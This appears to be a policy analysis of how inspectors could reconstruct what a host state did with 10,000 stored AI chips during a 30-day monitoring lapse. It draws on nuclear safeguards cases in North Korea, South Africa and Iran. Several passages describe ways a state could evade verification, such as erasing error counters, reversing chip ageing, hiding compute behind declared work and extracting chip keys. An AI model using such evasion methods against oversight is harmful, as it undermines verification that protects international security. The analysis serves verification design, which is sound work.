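After plutonium is separated, its plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 reaches about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Inspectors were not in North Korea in 1989, 1990 or 1991, but samples taken later pointed to separation in each of those years, so the account of a single campaign looked false.

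The clock could show when North Korea had separated plutonium, but not how much. Inspectors needed the history of the small reactor at Yongbyon to work out the amount. North Korea said most of the fuel in it was still the original load from 1986. If it had secretly replaced that load during the reactor's 1989 shutdown, it could have extracted enough plutonium from the old fuel for a weapon.

The fuel in the reactor held evidence on this point. A rod's burn-up, the amount of energy its uranium has released, depends on how long the rod has been in the reactor and how many neutrons reach it. Neutrons are more plentiful near the centre, so a rod with half the expected burn-up might have sat near the edge since 1986 or near the centre since 1989. Inspectors had to know where each rod came from to tell these histories apart, so the agency asked to select rods from known positions and set them aside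 as operators unloaded them.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 rods without agreeing to this. It claimed that inspectors could work out the rods' positions afterwards, but the agency disagreed. In early June Hans Blix, then its director general, told the UN Security Council that the agency had lost the opportunity to select and secure rods for later measurement. Every rod still existed, and inspectors could in principle have measured the burn-up of any of them, but they no longer knew which position each rod had come from.

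Some evidence may survive in other parts of the reactor. In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), the physicist Steve Fetter proposed measuring impurities in the graphite blocks that surround the fuel. Neutrons gradually change the isotopes of these impurities, and the blocks stay in place when operators replace the fuel, so the method could give an estimate of all the plutonium a reactor has ever produced. Inspectors have never had the access to use it at Yongbyon, and the reactor has run for many years since 1994. They would now have to subtract the later production from the total to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had produced by 1994.

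### South Africa opened its books

South Africa's pilot enrichment plant made highly enriched uranium outside safeguards from 1978 to 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much the plant could have produced during years when none of them had seen it.

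Three IAEA officials, Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, described the work in the agency's *Bulletin* in 1995. South Africa gave inspectors the plant's operating and accounting records from those years, let them visit sites that it had not declared as nuclear facilities, and made staff available to answer questions. The inspectors used these records to calculate a balance of uranium-235. Enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. It divides the uranium that goes in (the feed) into an enriched product and depleted waste, and the uranium-235 in these two must add up to the uranium-235 in the feed. If F is the amount of feed and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and waste, the amount of product P is

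P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and separates it into a product enriched to 90% and waste containing 0.30%. It will make about 458 kg of product. If the operator reports that amount of feed but only 400 kg of product, inspectors know something is wrong.

The same example shows how uncertain the method can be. If the waste contained 0.32%, the product would be 436 kg. A difference of two hundredths of a percentage point in the waste changes the answer by 22 kg, which contains 20 kg of uranium-235, compared with the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. In South Africa, the first balances also left some uranium-235 apparently unaccounted for, so the agency examined the waste and the operating records further. In 1993 it concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with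 the amount declared.

The agency had been checking South Africa's uranium for more than a year before the government officially disclosed what it had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The agency then brought in weapons specialists, who examined the remaining records, equipment and former weapons sites. South Africa had already destroyed much of the weapons programme's documentation, so the inspectors had to rely more on interviews and the remaining hardware for this part of the history.

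South Africa is the most encouraging of these cases, but its government wanted to be believed because it had given up its weapons and hoped to end its isolation. A host state that has just expelled inspectors from a chip storage site might also cooperate later, but only if it had a reason to.

### The archive Iran did not mean to share

The IAEA investigated covert nuclear work in Iran from 2002 to 2015, then paused while the nuclear deal was in effect, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran gave the agency limited help. At Parchin, a site linked to earlier weapons work, the agency let Iran collect its own environmental samples.

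In January 2018 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, removed part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Schiff describes documents on undeclared work with high explosives and detonators under Project Amad, an early weapons programme. The operation eventually led inspectors to a warehouse at Turquzabad, where they found particles of processed natural uranium that Iran could not credibly explain.

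Iran called the documents fabrications, and Israel had an interest in making Iran look guilty, so the inspectors' own samples mattered a great deal. Rauf reports that samples they took at three sites in 2019 and 2020 revealed nuclear material and contaminated equipment from activities Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. The particles were still detectable after about sixteen years. The IAEA assessed in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

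Even with the archive, the inspectors could not reconstruct everything. They thought Iran might have moved the material and equipment in late 2003 and early 2004, but they could not establish where these were now. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also notes that the agency found no evidence of a current illicit programme. Other governments learned of the 2003 secret too late to act on it at the time.

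Governments may try to speed up such disclosures. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward might tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi promised further efforts to protect confidential information. Under a chip agreement, a similar reward might persuade an engineer to talk about a lapse, but it could also give the host state a reason to refuse the recount.

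### What made reconstruction possible

Most of the successful reconstructions started from a physical trace of the prohibited or undeclared activity, such as the americium that built up after each separation of plutonium or the uranium particles that settled in a warehouse. Such traces can last for decades, but inspectors also need the information required to interpret them. In North Korea, they needed to know how the fuel had been arranged, and moving it was enough to make the measurement unusable.

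Recounting the chips in a store can itself disturb evidence, so returning inspectors should photograph every rack before they move any servers. They should also first record which chip is in which slot, how the cables run and what the equipment's logs contain. If chips carry physical traces of computation, inspectors will probably need to know where each chip was and what it was connected to.

Records made at the time helped most in South Africa, because inspectors could test them against physical quantities. To hide 50 kg of product, an operator would have had to alter the feed, product and waste records so that they still agreed, and inspectors could still have exposed the change by measuring the waste. Records that nobody can test in this way are less useful, because a host state could easily write a false log showing zero activity for 30 days.

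Cooperation gives inspectors access to traces, records and people, but a willing government may not be able to supply everything. Schiff thinks even a fully cooperative Iran might be unable to account fully for its centrifuge production. The strikes probably destroyed some records, Iran's opponents have killed key scientists, and Iran probably divided the work so that few people knew more than their own part. Witnesses can fill such gaps only while they are alive and remember, and while someone can put their accounts together.

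As a remedy, Schiff proposes that Iran first declare how many centrifuges it made and moved after February 2021, where the surviving ones are, and whether it built any undeclared plants. Inspectors would then visit the workshops, count and tag the remaining rotors and bellows and the machines that make them, check records of purchased parts and raw materials, and interview staff. She argues that even an imperfect declaration is useful because it gives inspectors an initial inventory they can use to identify discrepancies and makes concealment harder.

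The same approach could work for chips. Suppose the host state has to declare what each rack did on each of the 30 days before inspectors recount the 10,000 chips. If it claims that every rack was idle and an engineer's messages later show that one hall was running, other governments have a false declaration to act on. Without the declaration, the state could say that the hall had been doing harmless maintenance and that nobody had asked. The inspectors should ask for the declaration before they reveal their evidence, since a state that knows the evidence can write an account to fit it.

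### How far chips resemble centrifuges and uranium

If a chip store had a sound register before monitoring lapsed, Iran's uranium is a closer comparison than its centrifuges. In both cases, inspectors know what should be there and can check whether it still is. Chips do resemble centrifuges in that factories make both in large numbers, inspectors can count both, and a state can use either for permitted or prohibited work. But the centrifuge records that the IAEA lost were mainly about production, and a store with a sound register does not have that problem.

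| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges | Chips in a registered store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted count just before the gap | Yes, for June 2025 | Only of installed machines | Yes, if the register was sound |
| What inspectors can identify | Tagged cylinders, but not each kilogram inside | Individual machines, if tagged | Individual chips, if they have keys or fingerprints |
| Effect of use on the count | Further enrichment changes the quantities | None | None |
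| Product of prohibited use | More highly enriched uranium | Enriched uranium and waste | Data that the state can copy and move |

Inspectors may be able to establish the presence of chips more easily than that of uranium. A state can pour uranium from one cylinder into another, and a bomb can scatter it, but a chip remains a separate object with its own key and fingerprint.

Inspectors would face the centrifuge problem again if monitoring also lapsed at the factories that make the chips. A domestic factory that can make 5,000 chips a month could make up to 30,000 in six unmonitored months, three times the number in our example store. Inspectors could estimate an upper limit from the factory's machines and its purchases of materials, much as Schiff suggests for centrifuges. For imported chips, foreign manufacturers and shipping companies would hold some of the production and delivery records.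 Iran made its centrifuges at home, so it held most of the equivalent records itself.

The uranium comparison is much weaker for establishing what the chips did. The IAEA could calculate South Africa's past production because the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in either the enriched product or the large amount of waste. Inspectors can look for the feed, product and waste years later. The balance between them may reflect even the enrichment done by a centrifuge that has since disappeared.

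Computation has no such balance of materials. A training run produces a model, which the host state can copy onto storage drives and take away. The closest equivalent to feed is the electricity the run consumes, which leaves the building as heat. Inspectors who arrive a month later can't tell how much was used unless a meter they trust was running at the time.

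## Whether the chips were used during the lapse

Inspectors who find all 10,000 chips in place would next want to know whether the chips had been on, how much they had computed and what they had computed. Evidence that the chips were on is the easiest to find, while evidence of what they computed is the hardest to find and matters most, because running a permitted chatbot for a month can use the same amount of electricity as training a prohibited model for a month. Even without any evidence, inspectors can calculate the maximum amount of computation the chips could have done.

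### The most the chips could have computed

Let N be the number of chips, F the peak speed of each in operations per second, u the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice) and t the running time in seconds. The total computation is

C = N × F × u × t

For 10,000 H100-equivalents running for the whole 30 days at an assumed utilisation of 40%, this gives

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

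That is ten times the MIRI draft's ban threshold, and the chips would reach the threshold itself in 2.9 days. The earlier figure of 2.6 × 10^25 came from the draft's assumptions, which are more favorable to a violator.

The utilisation figure is the easiest to dispute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training, on an Nvidia A100. They reached 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 79% of the published peak. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the published peak but raised their measured speed by only a quarter. Training runs are usually slower than these tests because the chips spend part of each step exchanging data. An inspector who wanted an indisputable limit would assume 100% utilisation, though 40% would give a more realistic estimate.

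Preparation time lowers the limit, mainly for boxed chips, which the host state has to install and then repack before the inspectors return. A power shortage would also limit how many chips the state could run at full speed.

The network matters because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, for example, 128 chips fast links to each other but only slow links to everything else. If those restrictions stayed in place, the whole store could still do 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but only across about 78 separate runs. However, a host state could lay new cables during 30 days without inspectors.

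| What the host state could run | Most FLOP in one training run | Compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| 10,000 chips for 15 days, with 15 days lost to installing and repacking | 5.1 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| 2,857 chips for 30 days, with 2 megawatts available for the chips | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| 128 chips for 30 days, with only slow links to the others | 1.3 × 10^23 | About an eighth |

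With all 10,000 chips linked, the total would stay below the banned level only if preparation took more than 27 of the 30 days. Inspectors could test a claim about preparation time by watching a crew install one rack. But a state that had planned the lapse could have prepared an empty hall beforehand, so the test might overestimate how long preparation took during the lapse.

The host state might try to lower the limit by explaining what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets inspectors verify it, and shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The lapse in our example covers 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run large enough to be banned would need about 700,000. The state would therefore have to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours with evidence that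 the inspectors could check.

### Counters and logs on the chips

AI chips record some of their own faults. Their memory has error-correcting circuits that detect and count flipped bits. If a row of memory fails, the chip can replace it with a spare. According to Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics*, the board records these replacements in its own storage, and the system logs a code for each event.

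If a chip had two replaced memory rows in March and has three in May, it must have been on at some point in between, because a chip without power can't record an error. An unchanged count is much weaker evidence that the chip stayed off, since a healthy chip could run for a month without a new fault. Inspectors would need readings from before the lapse, and they should read the counters before running their own tests, because those tests could add errors.

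The host state could erase these records. Nvidia's manual for its management software lists an administrator command that resets both the volatile error counters and the aggregate ones, which cover a longer period. Inspectors should find out whether the command clears the aggregate counts on the type of chip in the store. Anyone who controls a server can also delete the log files on its disk.

Counters can be wrong without any tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes H100s that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold. The number came from a miscalculation that a driver update fixed. An innocent host state could therefore have chips whose counters appear to have changed wildly during the lapse.

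Better records may be possible in future. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose using security features built into AI chips to log traces of the chips' activity, which inspectors could then analyse confidentially. They think this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method, but they expect that states could get around such features until researchers make substantial progress on securing them. A lapse would be a hard test of that security, because the host state would have the chips to itself for a month.

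### Ageing in the transistors

While a transistor conducts, the voltage needed to switch it on slowly rises, and most of the change is permanent. Researchers have used this change to detect recycled chips, which dealers salvage from old equipment and sell as new. Like the inspectors, these researchers have to detect past use in genuine chips that usually pass their performance tests.

In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) looked for ageing in static memory, the fast memory inside most processors. Each memory cell contains two circuits that compete when the power comes on, and the outcome determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. In a new chip, roughly half the cells start each way. If a cell holds a 1 for a long time, one circuit ages more and the cell becomes more likely to start as a 0. Holding a 0 has the opposite effect. In the programs the team tested, the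 average bit held a 1 only 23% of the time, so the memory of a used chip drifted towards starting with more 1s.

The team used heat and high voltage to give microcontrollers the equivalent of five years' wear. When the team didn't know which program had run, their test distinguished new chips from used ones with 84.1% accuracy after five years of use and 72.9% after about five months, compared with 50% for guessing. After one month, accuracy was about 65% even in the easiest case, where memory held the same values throughout. The team estimates that the test needs at least a month of realistic use to do better than guessing, so a 30-day lapse is right at the limit.

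Ageing also slows the signals inside a chip. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) reports more encouraging results from a test that measures these delays. The test identified benchmark circuits as used after as little as one month of ageing. On one circuit, the measured shift rose from −0.63 when new to 12.39 after a month and 39.47 after a year.

Williams and colleagues tested small microcontrollers, and the delay test's results are for standard benchmark circuits, so inspectors can't assume that either method would be as accurate on an AI chip such as the H100. They might also need the manufacturer's help to read an AI chip's memory before its start-up software overwrites it.

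Even if the methods did transfer, they would work best on chips that were new when they went into storage. Williams and colleagues found that more than 60% of the change over five years happened in the first 4.6 months. A month of use would therefore change a chip that had already spent three years in a data centre much less than a new one. A test that only separates new chips from used ones would classify the older chip as used whether or not it had run during the lapse.

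Inspectors could get around this by comparing each chip with its own earlier reading, which they already have if they used memory start-up values to fingerprint the chips before the lapse. Williams and colleagues describe methods that identify a chip from memory cells that are insensitive to ageing and estimate how much it has been used from sensitive cells in the same memory.

Having thousands of chips also helps. Suppose a test wrongly flags 35% of unused chips as used and correctly flags 65% of used ones. It would be nearly uninformative for a single chip, but in a sample of 300 it would flag about 105 if all of them had stayed off and about 195 if all of them had run. Chance would typically move either number by only about eight. This calculation assumes that the errors on different chips are independent. If a warm storeroom had shifted every reading in the same direction, sampling more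 chips would not correct the error.

The host state could also try to reverse the ageing by making the memory hold the opposite values. At the voltage and temperature that Williams and colleagues used, offsetting one month's ageing would take less than three hours. If a built-in regulator stopped the state from raising the voltage, heat alone would speed up the process only about 1.8 times on one of the microcontrollers they studied, so offsetting the month would take about 17 days. Leaving the chips off helps the state a little, since six weeks without power reduced the test's accuracy by about 7%.

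Manufacturers could make it easier to tell whether a chip has been used by building an ageing sensor into it. One design uses a ring oscillator, a loop of circuits that runs more slowly as it ages. Williams and colleagues report that such systems can detect a month of moderate use with more than 99% accuracy, but in 2020 they knew of no products that contained them.

### Wear on the surrounding equipment

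Using a boxed chip means plugging it in and cooling it, which may scratch its contacts, leave dust in its heat sink or disturb the paste between the chip and the heat sink. For racked chips, the fans, pumps and storage drives are probably better evidence of use. Many drives record how many hours they have been on and how much data has been written to them, and a training run would raise both counts because developers regularly save copies of the model during training.

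Inspectors would need close-up photographs and drive readings from before the lapse to tell new wear from old. They would also need trials on servers with known histories to find out how often an unused server looks used. Even then, a careful violator could replace the fans, cables and drives, which cost very little compared with the chips. Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch a state that was in a hurry.

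### Electricity, fuel and cooling records

At full power, 10,000 H100s would use about 5,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days, not counting cooling. A training run just large enough to be banned would use about 490 megawatt-hours. Either amount would stand out on the electricity bill of a warehouse that normally uses power only for lights and alarms.

The extra electricity use might not stand out at a working data centre. If the site's permitted chips draw 50 megawatts, they use 36,000 megawatt-hours a month, and another 490 megawatt-hours would add only 1.4%. The host state could explain the increase as a busy week, or slow its permitted work so that the total did not rise. Inspectors would at least need bills from several normal months for comparison.

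Generators would keep the extra electricity off the bill, but they need fuel. At about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, a run that reached the ban's threshold would need roughly 120,000 litres, or several tanker deliveries. Cooling also leaves records, because some systems evaporate large amounts of water and the controllers on pumps and chillers often log running hours.

The host state or its companies would hold most of these records and could alter them. Records held abroad, such as those of a neighbouring country's grid operator or a satellite company, would be harder to change. Inspectors could also compare the records with each other, as they did in South Africa. The heat removed by the cooling system should roughly match the electricity the site used, although inspectors could no longer measure that heat directly.

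### What a trusted power meter could add

The best evidence would come from a power meter that the inspectors own and trust, if it kept recording after the cameras and other instruments stopped. Monitoring equipment can keep recording during a lapse, as the IAEA's cameras in Iran did for a time. If a sealed meter covered every power supply to the building and recorded almost no power use for 30 days, the chips inside were off. An innocent host state could then clear itself, at least for chips that never left the building.

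A meter is most useful if the agreement requires stored chips to be off rather than idle. Kimpson and colleagues found that a cold, idle A100 draws about 63 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 630 kilowatts, which is easy to detect in a building where everything should be off.

If the agreement lets chips stay on while idle, the host state could hide some AI work. The same A100 idled at 96 watts just after heavy work, and a meter can't show which idle state a chip is in. On Kimpson and colleagues' figures, this uncertainty about idle power could hide AI work equal to about 5% of an A100's capacity, although they write that an idle machine offers "almost no cover" for hidden work. If the same were true of H100s, 5% of our store's full capacity over 30 days would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than the ban allows.

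Once a meter shows that the chips were working, inspectors still have to convert the energy used into FLOP. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on data chosen to use a lot of energy.

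Suppose a trusted meter shows that a store of A100s used 1,000 megawatt-hours. On those figures, the chips could have done between 1.8 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the inspectors would not know whether they had done about a fifth of the ban's limit or more than four times the limit. Knowing that all the work was 16-bit would narrow the range to between 1.6 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but even a perfectly accurate meter would not narrow it further.

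The uncertainty is larger if the chips also had permitted work to do. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most computation that an operator could hide behind its declared work:

hidden FLOP ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared FLOP + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy used per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything except computation, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. An operator can run its declared work with as little energy as possible, claim that it used a lot, and use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

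If the inspectors have a trusted meter and know the format of the declared work, the worst case for an A100 is hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work can use faster 8-bit ones. This is a theoretical limit that an operator may not be able to reach. In a test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 times the machine's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work.

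Inspectors can reduce the worst case to 0.059, but only if they re-run the declared work on their own hardware, observe the chip's clock speed, and make favourable assumptions about the hidden work. No method for observing the clock is ready to deploy. The measurements also come from the built-in energy counters of single chips, and an external meter on a whole building would be less precise.

A store that should have been switched off is much easier to check. It has no declared work, so the first term of the formula is zero and the operator can't pass hidden work off as permitted work.

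### Recognising a training run

A detailed power record may also show what kind of work the chips were doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. Chips used to answer users' questions process a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use tends to be less regular.

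In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to find this cycle in a whole facility's power supply. Their software divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a frequency that stands out in each one. It then finds the best path through the frames, letting the frequency drift slowly because faults and temperature changes alter the speed of a real run. If the path stands out strongly enough, the software reports training.

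The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Disguise lowers the detection rate and raises the operator's costs. The researchers simulated all the power traces. They based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they had to build the model of ordinary chatbot use themselves and have not checked it against real traces.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An electricity company's records, which typically give one figure for every 15 or 30 minutes, would be too infrequent to be useful here. Two readings a second for 30 days would take up only about 20 megabytes, so a sealed meter with its own battery and memory could keep the whole record until the inspectors came back.

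The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute period. A 30-day lapse contains 8,640 of these periods, so an innocent facility would produce about 86 false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the month as a whole. Kimpson and colleagues propose a way to combine the results from many periods, which falsely flagged about 0.15% of facilities in their simulations of a full day.

Instruments closer to the chips can be more informative. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who clamped a very fast probe to a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They also cite Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who reached 98.2% accuracy using the chip's own readings, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Both methods need far more access than a meter on the building's power supply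 does, and the second relies on readings from hardware that the operator controls.

### Why it is hardest to establish what the chips computed

A training-like cycle doesn't prove that the chips were training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including chatbot requests that arrived at regular intervals, and their classifiers labelled each as training at least 97% of the time. Even a correct detection would not show which model the chips were training, what data they used or whether the resulting model was any good.

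Knowing the total computation would not settle this either. A total of 10^25 FLOP could be one run at ten times the ban threshold or more than a thousand runs each small enough to need no approval. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that totals are too coarse to verify many of the rules states might agree on. He wants evidence that can identify each piece of work.

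His proposal depends on capturing that evidence while the chips are running. Devices on the network record the data that passes between machines. The host state keeps the records, and the inspectors receive a hash of each one, a short code that lets them check later whether anyone has changed it. The inspectors then choose some records at random, and the state has to enter them into a secure system that checks them against the hashes. If the devices stop for 30 days, there are no hashes for that period, and the state can write whatever records it likes.

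Inspectors are unlikely to learn from the chips themselves whether they were used during the lapse. The chips' main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Ageing can preserve a faint imprint of data in static memory, and Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered secret keys this way. But an imprint forms when a memory cell holds the same value for a long time, and a training run constantly overwrites static memory, so inspectors would be unlikely to recover even a few values, let alone a model.

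Drives and backup systems might still hold pieces of the program, the training data or the model. Inspectors should look for them, since even a half-deleted copy could show what the run was for. But the host state has had a month to remove drives, so finding nothing on the remaining ones would prove very little.

### Why trained weights outlast the chips

A training run produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights are ordinary data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion of them, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Someone could carry a copy out of the building on a single pocket-sized storage drive.

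Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total, more than enough to hold DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of that size is just small enough that the MIRI draft would not require the state to declare it. The state could also keep the weights offline for years and later use them as a starting point for further training.

Seizing or destroying the 10,000 chips would prevent the host state from using them for another run, but the state would still have the finished model. Inspectors could demand that it hand over the weights and delete every other copy, but they could not confirm that it had done so, because copies are identical to the original and copying the weights need not leave a trace in them.

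Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring it closely. That could work while inspectors control what passes through the doors and network cables. Once the inspectors have left, the host state can copy the weights out in an afternoon, and restoring the same security a month later would protect only the copies still inside.

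## Whether designs, firmware or keys were copied

During the lapse, the host state could also have copied information from the chips. Unlike theft, copying leaves the chips in place, so the inspectors could find all 10,000 chips in our example and match every one to the register even if the host state had copied everything it wanted.

A stored chip holds three kinds of information worth copying: its circuit layout, its firmware and its secret keys. The layout is the arrangement of its transistors and the metal wires between them. The firmware is mostly ordinary data in the board's memory. The keys are numbers, often only a few dozen bytes long, that the chip uses to prove its identity or location. A state whose own companies designed the chips can probably get all of this without a lapse in monitoring, so copying matters most for imported chips, such as Nvidia chips in China.

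### Copying the layout

Analysts usually read a layout by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Electrons don't travel far into the material, so each layer has to be removed to see the next, which destroys the chip. A single chip can require tens of thousands of images, according to Woo's *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (2020). Baker and colleagues point out that analysts could work faster by stripping several copies of the chip at once, each to a different layer, but this uses up more chips.

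X-rays can image a chip without anyone removing its layers. In ptychography, an X-ray beam scans the chip in small overlapping steps, a detector records how the chip scatters the beam at each step, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports imaging part of a commercial chip in enough detail to show individual transistors. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which software traced some of the wiring in one layer of a chip, and all the connections were correct when compared with the original design file.

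The chip may not work after imaging, even though researchers call these methods non-destructive. For the transistor-level image, the team cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Laminography, a variant that tilts the beam, avoids the cutting, but Woo reports that the team first polished the silicon down to 20 micrometres. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*, a 2022 paper on a different X-ray method, explains that the chip stops working during preparation and that "non-destructive" means researchers can repeat the measurement.

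Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-rays can image "fully intact" dies. But a die is the bare piece of silicon, and an H100's die shares a package with its memory. Removing the die would probably ruin the unit.

Imaging a whole AI chip this way would also take far too long. The laminography team needed 60 hours to scan a circle 40 micrometres wide at 19-nanometre resolution. An H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres, roughly 650,000 times the area of that circle. The state could save time by imaging only one copy of each repeated part, since an H100 uses 132 copies of its main processing block. The last column of this table assumes this cuts the work to a hundredth.

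| Imaging speed, using one machine | Resolution | Whole H100 die | A hundredth of the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography experiment, 2019 | 19 nm | 4,400 years | 44 years |
| Holler and colleagues' forecast for a much brighter X-ray source | 50 nm | 2.8 years | 10 days |
| Transistor-level experiment, 2024 | 4 nm | 115,000 years | 1,150 years |
| The same, if 40 times faster | 4 nm | 2,900 years | 29 years |

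The 4-nanometre rows assume circuits 4 micrometres deep and the 2024 team's rate of 14,000 image elements a second. The last row uses a forecast from *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Physics Today, 2024) that upgrading the X-ray source could in theory cut data collection from 40 hours to one. Only one entry in the table fits within a 30-day lapse, and its resolution is too coarse to show the smallest wires in a modern AI chip.

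The fastest and sharpest of these methods also need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Woo counted more than a dozen suitable machines worldwide. Commercial laboratory scanners typically resolve features of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). But the technology is improving quickly. The US Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a new microscope that produces a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day.

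A state that wanted the complete layout of an AI chip would probably have to destroy several chips to get it, unless its secret laboratories were far ahead of the published work. Imaging one small part, such as the circuits that protect the keys, is much more realistic.

### Copying firmware and keys

Someone with enough control over the board may be able to read the firmware out of its memory without changing the contents or damaging the chip. The manufacturer can encrypt the firmware so that a copy is unreadable without the right key. If the manufacturer distributes firmware through updates, the host state may have had a copy long before the lapse.

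Keys are harder to copy because chip designers try to prevent anyone from reading them. Some attacks require opening the package, which can leave visible damage or destroy the chip. Others exploit a software flaw or measure signals the chip gives off while it works, and may leave no mark.

Scher and Thiergart report that H100s contain a secret key of this kind but that it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that commercial designs often wouldn't be secure enough for an international agreement, partly because companies hurry to release new chips and buyers can't easily judge security. The threat also differs because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out, the attacker could be the chip's own user, perhaps a government with a strong military or economic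 motive.

The number of keys a state could copy in 30 days depends mainly on the method. If each chip has its own key and the attack involves opening the package, copying 1,000 keys means opening 1,000 chips. A software flaw could expose the keys of every chip of the same type, and the state could automate the copying.

### When a recount would notice

| Information | Effect of copying on the chip | What a recount could notice |
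|---|---|---|
| Whole layout | Destroys it, with the methods now practical | A missing chip, or a substitute |
| Firmware | None if someone reads it electronically | Nothing |
| Secret keys | From none to complete destruction | Damaged or dead chips, or nothing |

If the host state destroyed ten chips to study them, a full count would be ten short unless the state had put substitutes in their place. Sampling would probably miss ten good substitutes among 10,000 units unless the sample was very large. The state could instead say that the ten chips had broken, but broken chips stay on the register under the MIRI draft, so it would have to produce the remains. A die stripped layer by layer should look very different from one that had burned out.

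Inspectors may also be able to see signs that a chip was prepared for X-ray imaging. According to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), manufacturers increasingly sell chips without a plastic covering over the silicon. On such a chip, inspectors could take off the heat sink and use an ordinary microscope to look for polishing.

X-rays can leave a trace. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) classes X-ray scanning of a chip package as a destructive method because of the radiation. In *State-of-the-Art Flash Chips for Dosimetry Applications* (2018), researchers exposed flash memory chips to X-rays and found that the number of faulty bits rose with the dose. If a board's flash memory had been in the beam, inspectors might find more errors in it than before, but as with the chips' own error counters, they would need a reading from before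 the lapse. The host state could avoid leaving this trace by shielding or replacing the flash chip.

Dead chips could be a sign that someone tried to extract keys. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposed enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A state still learning to defeat the enclosure would probably lose some chips. If 40 of 10,000 chips died during 30 days when all were supposed to be off, inspectors would have good reason to open those 40 first.

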